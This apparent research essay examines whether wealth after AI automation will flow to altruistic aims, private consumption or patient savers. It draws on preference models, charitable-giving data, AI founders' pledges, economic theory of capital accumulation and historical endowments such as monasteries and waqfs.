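In the worked example, where preferences are linear, the shared good gets money only if at least 5 billion people hold resources and act together. Forethought therefore tentatively recommends spreading power widely, as long as governments can still collect taxes. This recommendation counts against both a dictator and a universe of millions of independent states.

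Spreading power without coordination can reduce spending on a shared good. Suppose each person's satisfaction is √x + (1/3)√g, where x is her private spending and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good. The method in Forethought's appendix implies that a dictator would spend 10% of all resources on the shared good. A hundred people with equal shares and no agreement would spend about 0.1% on it, because each has less money and so gains more from extra private spending. If they coordinated, they would spend about 92%.

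A dictator sometimes spends more on the shared good than even a coordinated group would. Suppose 50 people share 100 units of wealth. Each wants exactly one unit for private comfort and otherwise cares a little about the shared good, but would not give up any comfort for it even if the other 49 did too. They spend 50 units on comfort and 50 on the shared good. A dictator with the same preferences spends one unit on comfort and 99 on the shared good. The difference matters when there is barely enough wealth to make everyone comfortable. If the 50 people had a million units, they would spend 99.995% of them on the shared good, and the dictator's advantage would almost disappear.

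With fixed-share preferences, the number of people who hold the wealth makes no difference as long as they all give the same share. In practice, people will give different shares and want different things, and the comparison assumes that the dictator has the same moral aims as everyone else. A real dictator might spend the 99 units on shrines to himself. Moorhouse and MacAskill also see concentrated power as a serious obstacle to moral trade. The fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them has the right moral view, and someone with the right view but no resources has nothing to offer in a trade.

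## Do the very rich run out of things to buy for themselves?

Bargains would matter less if getting richer were enough to turn people towards moral aims. Dai suggested to Barnett that it eventually would be, and Forethought adds that, on this argument, even weakly altruistic people would spend nearly every new dollar on altruistic aims. Forethought thinks this is a decent reason to expect the altruistic share of resources to grow, but not to expect it to become the majority. Simple arithmetic shows why the size of that share depends so much on the exact shape of people's preferences.

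### Three kinds of preference

Suppose a woman's satisfaction is

a·ln(c) + b·g,

where c is what she spends on herself and g is what she spends on moral aims. The logarithm means that each doubling of her private spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, so she needs more and more money for the same gain. Her next private dollar is worth a/c to her, and her next moral dollar is always worth b. The two are equal when c = a/b, and she never spends more than that on herself. If a/b is $1 million, she gives nothing until she has $1 million. With $10 million she gives away 90%, and with $1 billion she spends only 0.1% on herself.

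One small change produces a fixed-share preference. Let her satisfaction be

0.97·ln(c) + 0.03·ln(g),

so that her own gifts also lose their worth as she makes more of them. Now she divides every budget 97 to 3.

Or go back to the first formula and add a selfish want that she never tires of:

a·ln(c) + s·y + b·g,

where y is her spending on this want. If s is even slightly larger than b, moral aims get nothing, however rich she becomes. With s at twice b, she spends $500,000 on ordinary comforts and everything else on y. If s is slightly smaller than b, y gets nothing and she behaves as she did at the start. Once she can afford her comforts, the size of her fortune has no effect on the outcome, and a tiny difference between s and b decides where all of it goes.

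Share of the budget that goes to moral aims:

| Budget | Satiable selfish wants (a/b = $1 million) | Fixed share of 3% | Linear selfish want, stronger than the moral one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| $10 million | 90% | 3% | 0% |
| $1 billion | 99.9% | 3% | 0% |

In the top row, where household budgets like the ones Barnett cites belong, the three people are almost impossible to tell apart.

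### Selfish wants that might never run out

Longer life is the most ordinary candidate for a linear selfish want. Forethought suggests that someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth, and his model shows why extra years differ from extra purchases. With η at 2, a year's satisfaction is 7 − 1/c, where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of the US average, about $40,000. The average American gets 6 units a year, and infinite consumption would give 7. More consumption can therefore improve that person's year by no more than a sixth, while another year of life at today's standard adds 6 units. On these numbers, a year of life is worth about $240,000 to the average American and about $28 million to someone who consumes ten times as much.

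As long as investments earn 5%, $20 million provides $1 million a year indefinitely, so even someone who lived forever would need only a small part of a billionaire's fortune. But in the long run, when growth has ended and every year of life draws on a finite store of energy, living twice as long will use twice as much of it.

The very rich might also keep spending on copies of themselves. Forethought also imagines people who want galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to their own image that benefit nobody. Few people today report such wants, though nobody has had the chance to act on them.

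People with linear wants might not need to be common to have a large influence. Forethought argues that they are likely to end up with most of the resources because they are more willing to gamble. Suppose a woman with satiable wants owns claims to 1,000 distant star systems, but there is a 99% chance that aliens have already occupied all of them. She would gladly swap the claims for one safe system near home, which is all she needs. Someone with linear wants would accept that trade, since the claims are worth ten systems on average. After enough such trades, the average person's preferences would matter much less than those of the people who always want more, so it would be crucial to know whether they want it for themselves.

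### Goods wanted for rank

Economists call something a *positional good* if people want it because it puts them ahead of others. Forethought's example is a person who wants to own more galaxy-sized art installations than a cosmic rival does. If both rivals spend $1 billion, neither is ahead. If both become ten times richer and spend $10 billion, neither is ahead then either, and each has as much reason as before to build one more. A growing economy can give everybody a bigger house, but people who each want the biggest house in town can't all be satisfied at any level of wealth.

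Still, competition for rank need not absorb all the wealth of the very rich. A person who wants an ever larger lead may have a linear want, but one who only wants to come first will stop bidding when first place costs more than it is worth to her. People can also compete for rank without using up many resources. If a collector pays $1 billion for a painting to outdo another collector, the seller can then decide how to use the money. A $1 billion yacht, by contrast, takes steel and years of labour that could have gone to something else.

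People also compete for rank by giving. Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, wrote in 1889 that a man who dies rich "dies disgraced". The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* contrasts him with the railway owner Cornelius Vanderbilt. Carnegie gave away about $350 million, the bulk of his fortune, while Vanderbilt gave comparatively little apart from $1 million to found Vanderbilt University. If more of the rich had adopted Carnegie's idea of disgrace, the desire for rank would have led them to give more to charity.

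### Keynes's forecast and lottery winners

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished needs we feel whatever other people have from needs we feel only because satisfying them puts us above other people. He accepted that the second kind may be insatiable, but thought people would satisfy the first kind fairly soon. He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher, and a fifteen-hour working week would be enough for most people.

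Keynes was about right on growth. Americans are now more than five times richer per head than they were in 1930. But the average American worker still works about 1,800 hours a year, or 35 a week. Even in Germany, where hours are among the shortest in the world, the average is around 1,350, or 26 a week. People have used some of their gains to work less, including through longer schooling and retirement, but they have used much more to buy goods.

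This is fair evidence that wants do not run out at five times the income of 1930. It is weaker evidence about altruism, because Keynes expected satisfied people to work less, and leisure is a form of private consumption. If he had been right, people would have had more free time but no extra money to give to strangers.

Studies of lottery winners isolate the effect of wealth better, because chance decides who becomes richer. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) matched Swedish lottery players to official records and found that winners cut their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, so someone who won $1 million would earn roughly $10,000 less a year. This suggests that most winners still had uses for a salary.

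In *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (2011), Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues studied a Dutch lottery that draws a postcode and pays everyone there who bought a ticket. Winners' extra spending went mainly to cars and other durable goods. Next-door neighbours who hadn't entered spent more on cars than other non-entrants did, as one would expect if people want a car partly to keep up with their neighbours. But the prize was only €12,500 per ticket, and even the larger Swedish prizes mostly took people from ordinary incomes to comfortable ones. Both studies involve far less wealth than it would take for the first and second formulas to give very different results.

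### What people give as they get richer

Meer and Priday (2021), in *Generosity Across the Income and Wealth Distributions*, used a survey that interviews the same American families every two years. EconoFact's *Are Rich People Really Less Generous?* (2020), Priday's summary of an earlier version, gives the sample as 10,665 households between 2000 and 2016. The share of income given away hardly changed between the poorest households and those on about $414,000 a year, with averages ranging from 1.44% to 2.01% across the income groups. Earlier studies that found the poor to be the most generous counted retired people with large savings and small incomes as poor. Without an adjustment for such cases, households on less than $11,200 appear to give away a third of their income.

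This flat line looks like a fixed-share preference, but another of their results suggests that the share rises with income. When the same household's income rose from $60,000 to $70,000, or about 17%, its giving rose by about 26%. Some of this increase comes from households that had given nothing and began to give.

The survey included only two households with incomes above $2 million. For richer people, EconoFact uses tax tables, which are less detailed. Households with incomes of $2 million to $5 million gave away 3.44% of their income on average, and those with incomes of $10 million or more gave away 8.6%. The second group gave an average of $2.6 million, so their average income must have been about $30 million. If they had the satiable preference in the table, with private spending that stops rising at $1 million a year, they would have given away about 97% of their income.

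Giving does seem to rise among the very richest, but far more slowly than it would if they quickly ran out of things to buy. Part of the rise may be due to tax law. American donors can deduct gifts from their taxable income, so giving away a dollar costs someone in the top bracket little more than 60 cents. A person who sells a company may also make several years' worth of gifts in the year of the sale.

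Economic growth has had even less effect on the share of income Americans give away. According to Foundation Source, a firm that helps run private foundations, American giving was 1.9% of GDP from 2009 to 2011 and 2.0% in 2025, and its highest level in 40 years was 2.3%, in 2021. American incomes roughly doubled over those 40 years. *As America Nears 250, Giving USA 2026 Highlights Changing Giving Trends* (2026), from the charity monitor Give.org, reports that individual giving fell from 2.4% of disposable income in 2000 and 2005 to 1.7% in 2025. These figures support Barnett's comparison with our ancestors, which lacked long-run data.

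Not all of this money is altruistic spending as defined here. Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) lists $152 billion for religion, much of which presumably pays for the donors' own congregations, and $92 billion for education. International affairs received $33 billion, or about 0.1% of GDP.

### Billionaires

Billionaires are the best available test, since they have far more money than they could plausibly spend on ordinary comforts. Forethought puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they could spend $800 billion a year without getting poorer, but they give only about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or about 6% of that amount. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that even vast wealth won't greatly increase the share that people give away.

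The low figure doesn't show that billionaires prefer private consumption to giving. A billionaire with $10 billion who gives at the average rate donates about $31 million a year. If she also spends $31 million on houses, staff and aeroplanes, half her spending goes to charity, and she reinvests the other $438 million of her return. She may well have all the comforts she wants, but the surplus hasn't gone to moral aims either. She might be saving it for a large gift later, for her heirs, to keep control of her company, or because she likes to climb the list of the world's richest people. The last two motives could have no natural limit.

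The record of charitable pledges suggests that much of the saved money never reaches charity in the donor's lifetime. The Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started in 2010, asks very rich people to give away at least half their wealth. Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025) cites a report by the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, which found that the original American signers' combined wealth had grown by 283% in 15 years. Much of what they gave went into private foundations, which may hold it for decades. Of the 22 American signers who had died, nine had given away at least half their wealth, including Chuck Feeney, who gave his entire $8 billion fortune. The other 13 had given less than half, though the courts were still settling some of their estates.

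Nine out of 22 is a low rate for keeping a promise, but it is far more than we would expect from a fixed share of 3%. However, people who sign a pledge are not typical billionaires. Carnegie and Vanderbilt were both enormously rich but wanted different things, so an average over such people describes neither of them.

### Foreign aid

Voters also spend money on strangers through their governments. Most social spending mixes concern for others with insurance for oneself. Foreign aid is a cleaner case, because the people who receive it can't vote in the donor country, and the taxpayers who fund it don't expect to need it. (It isn't perfectly clean. Governments also use aid to buy influence, and they count some of the cost of housing refugees at home.)

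In the early 1960s rich countries gave a little over 0.5% of their national income in aid. By 2024 they gave about 0.33%, or $212 billion, even though their incomes per head had at least tripled. Only a handful met the 0.7% target that the United Nations adopted in 1970. In 2025 the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, and Britain, France and Germany cut their aid budgets. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles the figures, forecast that year that aid would fall by 9% to 17%. A 17% fall would leave it at about 0.27% of national income.

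These governments had plenty of money by historical standards, but they had other priorities, including defence, and voters did little to stop them. Aid has still grown greatly in absolute terms since the 1960s, and it has paid for a lot of vaccines and food. But aid's share fell by more than a third over those sixty years, even before the cuts. It should have risen if people turn to helping distant strangers once their own needs are met.

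### Pledges from AI fortunes

The people AI has already made rich have promised much more. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven founders planned to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated each founder's fortune at $3.7 billion at the time. Ten months later, the company sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the pledge was worth $112 billion at the sale price.

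That implies the founders held about $140 billion, or $20 billion each if their stakes were equal. After giving away 80%, each would keep about $4 billion, slightly more than each had in January. This makes the pledge easier to keep than it sounds, but it is still far more generous than the 6% that Forethought estimates for billionaires in general. Each founder would also keep far more than the $1 million they would keep under the satiable preference in the table.

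Little of this money can have reached charities yet. In documents for the share sale, Anthropic described the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. They also can't sell most of their shares for several months, and must hold some for up to a year.

Anthropic's employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, which the company will match with about $53 billion more at a price of $95 a share. Many of them must wait until spring 2027 to sell or give away most of their shares. They can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which let a donor take the tax deduction now and choose the charities later, with no deadline for paying out. The company has put another 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a fund that it owns, and it hasn't announced when the fund will start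 to distribute money. Its other promises are far smaller, including $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 of that has gone to a food bank and three other local causes.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a slightly longer record. It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.025% of the roughly $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights it held at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In October 2026 the foundation announced another $50 million for 163 nonprofits, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). One year's grants are a poor guide to what it will do, because most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares and a company restructuring only settled the size of its stake late in 2025.

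KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna moved their stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it. Coefficient Giving, the funder they back, has directed more than $8 billion to causes such as global health and animal welfare since 2014. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted in the same article, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Part of the reason may be that finding good uses for billions of dollars takes staff and time.

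We shouldn't assume that Anthropic's founders are typical of the future rich. Many of them have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that encourages giving to whatever does the most good, and some were discussing charity before they had any money. The altruistic share could be far higher than national averages suggest if people like them end up with a large part of the wealth from AI, but they are a poor guide if it goes to people with the habits of ordinary billionaires.

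### A million times richer

All of these data come from a narrow range of incomes. The highest, $30 million a year, is about 2,700 times the lowest, $11,000. A forecast about the owners of star systems has to extrapolate by another factor of a million or more, so small differences in method lead to very large differences in the result. Among Americans with incomes of $30 million, the ratio of giving to all other uses of income is about 4.6 times as high as among those with $414,000. If that ratio kept rising with income at the same pace, someone with an income a million times larger than $30 million would give away about 93% of it, but the data are also consistent with the share staying at 8.6%, its level at $30 million.

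The things money can buy will also change. Nobody today can buy another healthy century, a copy of themselves or a galaxy, so the rich have never had to choose between these and charity. Today's billionaires may give partly because they have so little left to buy. If so, their generosity is a poor guide to what they would do once such things were for sale, and the figures above are too optimistic about altruism. But better technology could also make giving more attractive, since donors who now struggle to find a reliable charity might be able to see exactly what each dollar achieves.

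The evidence counts strongly against quick satiation. If most people's selfish wants gave way to altruism at a few million dollars, it would be obvious in tax returns by now. The evidence fits most people giving away a roughly fixed share of their money, with perhaps a slow rise in that share among the very rich. We can't use it to estimate how many people have unlimited selfish wants, because hardly anything that serves such wants has been for sale. A treatment that added ten healthy years for $100 million would be a far better test, because economists could see whether people who could afford it, and had been giving their money away, kept giving.

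## Do the most patient savers end up owning nearly everything?

A billionaire who reinvests most of her returns gets richer faster than people who spend theirs, though she has not yet decided what her money is for. If this continued for long enough, whoever saved most would own nearly everything, and the behavior of the average household or even the average billionaire would hardly matter. Christiano's argument that patient people will shape the distant future depends partly on this.

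At the end of a 1928 paper on saving, the mathematician Frank Ramsey imagined families that last forever and discount the future at different rates. He thought society would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980) proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, for a simple economy in which nobody can borrow and nothing changes from year to year.

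Suppose the most patient household discounts the future at 3% a year and all the others at 4% or more. The patient household keeps saving as long as investments earn more than 3%. With a fixed number of workers, each new machine is less useful than the last, so this saving pushes the interest rate down to 3%, where the household no longer gains by adding to its wealth. The others don't think 3% is worth waiting for, so they spend their capital until they have none left and then live on their wages.

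Whether an economy reaches this point depends on details of the model. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, prove that if time is continuous, the most patient household always owns all the capital after some finite time. But economists have also constructed examples in which households make decisions at intervals, as in Becker's model, and ownership keeps shifting. In one example, even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

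Ramsey also assumed that a finite income could make a family as satisfied as it could be. His thrifty families reach that income and then stop getting richer. So even in the original version, the patient class owns the capital but doesn't want ever more of it.

### How long it takes

In Becker's model, impatient households can always work for wages. If machines do all the work, these households earn no wages, and the interest rate may stay high however many machines people build. Hayashi explains that at a constant interest rate, households generally split into those whose wealth shrinks towards zero and those whose wealth grows without limit.

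The speed of the split is easy to work out if satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption. In the earlier formula for an investor's best plan, η is then 1, so consumption grows at r − δ. A person who lives entirely on her investments achieves this by spending a fraction δ of her wealth each year. Her wealth earns r and loses δ, which gives

growth rate of wealth = r − δ.

If investments earn 10%, someone who discounts the future at 2% gets 8% richer every year and someone who discounts it at 3% gets 7% richer. Now let the patient savers start with 1% of all wealth and everyone else with 99%, with discount rates one percentage point apart. After t years,

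patient savers' wealth / everyone else's wealth = (1/99) × e^(0.01t).

The patient savers own 2.7% of everything after a century. They reach half after about 460 years, and after 1,000 years they own 99.6%.

The interest rate cancels out of this formula, so faster growth does not make the patient savers' share rise faster. Fifty years of growth at 18% a year could take an economy most of the way to the limit set by the sunlight that reaches Earth, but over that time the patient savers' share would rise only from 1% to 1.6%.

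But people also differ in η, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as a person consumes more, and in a fast-growing economy this can matter more than patience. Suppose investments earn 20% a year. A patient woman with a discount rate of 1% and an η of 2 plans for her wealth to grow by (20 − 1)/2 = 9.5% a year, so she spends 10.5% of it annually. An impatient man with a discount rate of 5% and an η of 1 plans for growth of 15% and spends only 5%. If people like him start with 1% of all wealth and people like her own the rest, his group will own half in about 84 years. After full automation, the people who save the most may therefore be those whose wants are hard to satisfy, even if they aren't especially patient.

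Patient savers could also end up owning most of the remaining resources without ever using most of the total. Suppose growth has ended and civilisation lives on a fixed store of energy that earns no interest. Savers who start with 1% of the store and use their part more slowly than everyone else come to own nearly all of what remains, but they never use more than that original 1%. If civilisation instead lives on starlight that nobody can store, patient owners can use more than their original share, because they can lend this century's light in return for a larger share of the next century's.

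### Being right matters as much as being patient

People can also lose their wealth by holding mistaken beliefs. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved that in economies with *complete markets*, where people can trade in advance on every possible event, whether a person keeps any wealth in the long run depends only on her discount rate and her beliefs. People sell claims on futures they consider impossible and buy claims on futures they expect, so over a long enough time, only those whose beliefs were accurate hold claims on what actually happens.

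A small error in judging probabilities can cancel the advantage of being patient. Suppose an investor thinks a fair coin has a 43% chance of landing heads, and once a year she divides all her wealth between heads and tails in those proportions, at fair odds. On average she falls behind people who know the coin is fair by about 1% a year, which is the same advantage the patient savers had in the example above. A fund that saves for 460 years but slightly misjudges which industries or countries will prosper may therefore gain nothing from its patience.

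Besides accurate beliefs, the proof requires an economy's total resources to stay within fixed bounds, according to *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007), a survey of this research. The result may also fail when markets are incomplete, and real markets are far from complete. For example, nobody sells insurance against a government seizing a trust fund in the year 2400. In an incomplete market, over-optimistic investors may push stock prices so high that a sensible investor sees little point in saving, consumes more now and eventually loses her share of the wealth.

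### When capital replaces labour

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because whenever the rich accumulated more capital, the scarcity of workers made capital less valuable and labour more valuable. Full automation would remove this check on inequality.

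Trammell and Patel conclude that, without heavy redistribution, approximately everything would eventually belong to the people who are richest when automation arrives, or to their heirs. Within this group, it would belong to those who save most and invest for the highest long-run growth. They would also have to bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing this, because anyone who squandered a fortune could never earn it back.

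Trammell and Patel measure today's inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well above 0.9 for shares in public companies. They think the figure for income could settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate. The highest income figure ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

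Economists are less sure than they used to be about how much more the rich save. Van Langenhove (2026), in *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, shows that the usual method exaggerates the differences because it ignores people who move up or down the wealth ranking. *Do the Rich Really Save More*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, finds that the ratio of wealth to lifetime earnings, excluding gains in asset prices, is higher for the top tenth of earners but flat across most of the rest. Trammell and Patel's long-run argument requires only that some people keep saving more than others, for whatever reason, so these findings are not a serious problem for it. But they make it less obvious that today's rich will be those people.

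Trammell and Patel also expect the rich to earn better returns, because small investors can seldom invest in private firms. These firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell has since sounded less worried, and thinks AI might make it much easier for companies to sell shares to the public.

### How far capital's share would rise

In his reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot as machines get better at replacing workers. But he argues that labour's share can fall to nothing only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital grows without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if each additional machine earns enough to cover its depreciation and compensate savers for waiting, however many machines already exist.

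Fast progress makes this harder because last year's machines become obsolete. If an AI chip loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return on top of that, a new chip must earn at least 33% of its price each year. If returns fall below that, people stop adding capital. Owners of capital might then receive 70% or 80% of income, and workers the rest.

Albrecht's argument is a good reason to doubt that labour's share will fall to zero, but it gives little reason to doubt that the most patient savers will end up owning nearly all the capital. His middle case, where accumulation stops at some high level, resembles the economy Becker described, in which the most patient household owns all the capital. Savers could own every machine and receive 80% of income while everyone else lived on the other 20%. They would still be consuming, so Barnett's forecast would be right about at least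 that fifth of the economy.

### A race to save

People may start saving for reasons that have little to do with patience. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to take over all work at some unknown date. Households that are richer on that date control more of the AI labour. In the main version, a household that is 10% richer controls 10% more.

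Each household therefore has a reason to build up more wealth than the others before the date arrives. They begin by saving around 80% of output. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, depending on when people expect the AI, compared with about 3% if wealth has no effect on who controls it. In that case, households run down their capital for the first several years because they expect to be rich later.

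The households in the model are identical, so they all save the same amount. This is negative-sum competition in Carlsmith's sense, because they give up consumption without changing who owns what. They would all be better off agreeing to save less.

Maresca calls the saving rates extreme and expects real people to respond less. The model also fixes the total amount of AI labour, whereas real companies can build more data centres, so people would have less reason to compete for it. Still, the model shows why heavy saving in the years before full automation would be weak evidence of people's values. Someone might save heavily to fund vaccines in 2100 or because she fears ending up with nothing.

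### More children or more capital

In June 2026 Patel discussed these questions on his podcast with Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind. Imas expects many people to keep paying for services that involve a human, such as a doctor delivering a diagnosis in person. Patel wondered whether people with such tastes would lose out to people, firms or AI systems that pursue only growth.

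Imas suggested that evolution might favour a taste for human company. Imas thinks someone who is happy to let an AI stand in for friends and therapists is less likely to find a partner and have children than someone who feels that this is wrong. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in future.

Trammell thought the important difference was how quickly people tire of what capital can buy. If two people tire of it equally quickly, but one is fond of human therapists, she won't save much less than the other. But someone who wants to explore the universe, or expand her mind to the size of a galaxy, will always have a use for more capital, so she will save more and end up with most of the wealth. She may also have fewer children, but Trammell said this might not matter much if she can live forever.

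Imas and Trammell are partly talking about different things. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and save at the same rate, but one doubles in number each generation and the other stays the same size. After ten generations the first has about 1,000 times as many members, but each is only a thousandth as rich, so the families still have equal wealth. Children add to a family's wealth when they earn wages, and full automation would end wages, but children would still add to the family's voting power in any democracy. Trammell and Patel acknowledge in their essay that people with high birthrates could inherit the Earth after all if governments permanently capped inequality.

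Having children and saving may also go together. Stefanski and Trew (2019) point to evidence that patient people have more children and pass their patience on to them. They use this to explain why interest rates have fallen over thousands of years. If the pattern lasts, patient families could gain in both numbers and wealth.

### Wealth for its own sake

The discussion then turned to people who simply want to be rich. Patel said that Mark Zuckerberg could turn much more of his Meta shares into income and spend it, but prefers to let the company build data centres. Imas answered that tycoons have usually wanted admiration as well as money, and ended up building libraries. Patel replied that they built them because they were going to die.

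Imas doubts that many people want to accumulate wealth for its own sake, since most eventually have enough comforts and then care about status. But he had no answer to the suggestion that a few exceptions might be enough if wealth became very concentrated. Trammell said such exceptions have always existed but have not taken over the economy, because their children squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

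Someone who values wealth only for itself spends nothing, so her fortune grows at the full rate of interest. An otherwise identical altruist who gives away 1% of her wealth each year will have about a hundredth as much after 460 years. In the limit, this selects for power-maximising values, and an AI system might hold such values more consistently than any human. Patel's extreme case is a probe that lands in a solar system and uses everything there to build more probes, leaving nothing for private consumption or moral aims.

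A milder taste for wealth might have the opposite effect. *Time Preference And The Distributions Of Wealth And Income* (*Economic Inquiry*) models consumers who have different discount rates but all enjoy owning wealth for its own sake. The most patient don't end up with all of it, because an impatient person who enjoys having some savings will hesitate to spend the last of them.

### What the savers want

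Patient people save for very different reasons. Trammell mentioned political, philosophical and religious movements that might build up wealth to outdo each other in influence, and utilitarians who might save now to create vast numbers of happy beings later. Other savers may want their descendants to be rich forever, or monuments to themselves on every planet.

Selection for saving favors patient savers whatever their aims. Suppose altruists hold a tenth of the patient savers' 1%, or 0.1% of all wealth, and save at the same rate as the other patient savers. After 1,000 years their share will have grown a hundredfold to about 10%, but dynasties, churches, ideologues and collectors will own the other 90%. Altruists' eventual share depends mostly on the mix of motives among patient savers at the start, and there is hardly any data on this.

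Altruists may also find it harder to keep saving. If investments earn 20% a year and the price of helping someone stays the same, waiting another year always lets a donor help 20% more people, so a fund that followed this reasoning would never give anything away. To help anyone, the donor has to start giving at some point, and their wealth then falls behind that of savers who continue. In practice, the cheapest ways to help may disappear as the world gets richer, which is a reason to give earlier, but donors who do so also fall behind earlier.

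Institutions could make waiting easier. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to foundations and charitable trusts, especially those that commit to spending slowly. American foundations usually have to spend 5% of their assets each year, but they would still grow quickly if they earned 20%. AI could also help enforce a founder's wishes for centuries. This is probably the most encouraging part of the essay for people who hope that moral aims will receive a large share. But a charitable trust will pursue whatever aims its founder wrote down, which may be to end suffering or to promote one sect.

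### Gambles and distant claims

How people invest their savings matters too. Trammell and Patel expect the eventual winners to roughly follow the *Kelly rule*, under which an investor maximises the average logarithm of her wealth. If a gamble returns three times the stake half of the time and nothing otherwise, a Kelly investor stakes a quarter of her wealth each time and typically has about 1.8 times as much after ten rounds.

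Someone with linear preferences wants the highest average wealth, so she stakes everything each time. After ten rounds she has one chance in 1,024 of being 59,049 times richer, and otherwise she is broke. If 1,024 such people gamble independently, on average one of them will still have money, and that person will own far more than 1,024 Kelly investors combined. But there is a 37% chance that all of them are broke, and after a hundred rounds this is practically certain. People with linear preferences therefore gain as a group from a few large, separate gambles, such as claims to different regions of space, but lose if they keep gambling or all bet on the same AI company.

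Patient savers could also trade with people who care more about the near future. A woman who discounts at 1% a year values something she will receive in 1,000 years at about 1/21,000 of what it would be worth to her today. If she owned a share of a galaxy that nobody could use before then, she would sell it for almost nothing. An altruist who doesn't discount at all could buy an enormous amount of resources in the distant future with little money.

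Everyone else who doesn't discount the future could make the same trade, including people who want to fill those galaxies with copies of themselves. If they bid against the altruist, the price will rise to what the galaxies are worth to patient buyers, and they will no longer be a bargain. The trade also requires somebody to enforce a contract for a thousand years, possibly against owners who have changed their minds.

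### Monasteries, waqfs and family fortunes

Religious endowments are the closest historical examples of immortal savers. A medieval English monastery did not die or divide its land among heirs, and donors kept giving it more. Lawyers called this kind of ownership *mortmain*, or "dead hand". In 1279 Edward I restricted gifts of land to the Church, partly because the Crown was losing the dues it collected when landowners died. By the 1530s monasteries and other religious houses held perhaps a fifth to a quarter of England's land. Henry VIII then closed them all within about four years, took the land and sold much of it to pay for wars.

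Some Buddhist monasteries in China came closer to the patient saver in economists' models. They lent out donations through funds they called inexhaustible treasuries, so that the capital would keep producing income. In 845 the emperor Wuzong closed more than 4,600 monasteries, seized their land and made about 260,000 monks and nuns return to lay life and pay tax.

In the Islamic world, a founder could place property in a *waqf*, an endowment meant to support a mosque, a school or a family forever. By common estimates, waqfs held about half of Algeria's farmland in the mid-nineteenth century and a third of Tunisia's a few decades later. French colonial authorities took over many of those in Algeria. In 1826 the Ottoman sultan Mahmud II put major waqfs under a government ministry, which diverted much of their income to the state. Families used others for their own benefit. Founders often made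 themselves and their descendants the paid managers, so a waqf for a mosque could also preserve the family's wealth.

These institutions are an imperfect test of the model, because they grew mostly through new gifts and spent much of their income on buildings, prayer and alms instead of reinvesting it. Some also survived, such as Merton College, Oxford, which has had an endowment since 1264. But Merton has spent its income on scholars and owns only a tiny part of England. The seizures do show that a large, permanent fortune attracts rulers who need money. If only savers face a 1% chance each year of losing everything, that risk is enough to cancel the advantage of a discount rate one percentage point lower.

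Families have usually lost their fortunes without a king seizing them. Cornelius Vanderbilt left about $100 million in 1877. If it had grown 5% a year after all spending, it would now be worth over $140 billion. According to a well-known story, when 120 of his descendants met in 1973, none was a millionaire. The family had built mansions, divided the money and kept too much of it in railways.

Patel thinks bad investments explain much of this. Before index funds, an heir could not easily buy a small piece of the whole economy, and most of the growth came from a few companies that were easy to miss. He suggested that the Rockefellers would be trillionaires if their fortune had kept pace with the economy. That estimate seems too high. John D. Rockefeller had a fortune equal to about 1.5% of US annual output when he died in 1937, and the same proportion today would be a little under $500 billion,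 which is still far more than his descendants have.

AI might remove several of these causes of decline. An heir could rely on an excellent adviser, a trust could stop her from spending the capital, and a founder who lived for centuries would need no heirs. The state could still tax or seize the fortune, however.

### Taxes, seizure and early decisions

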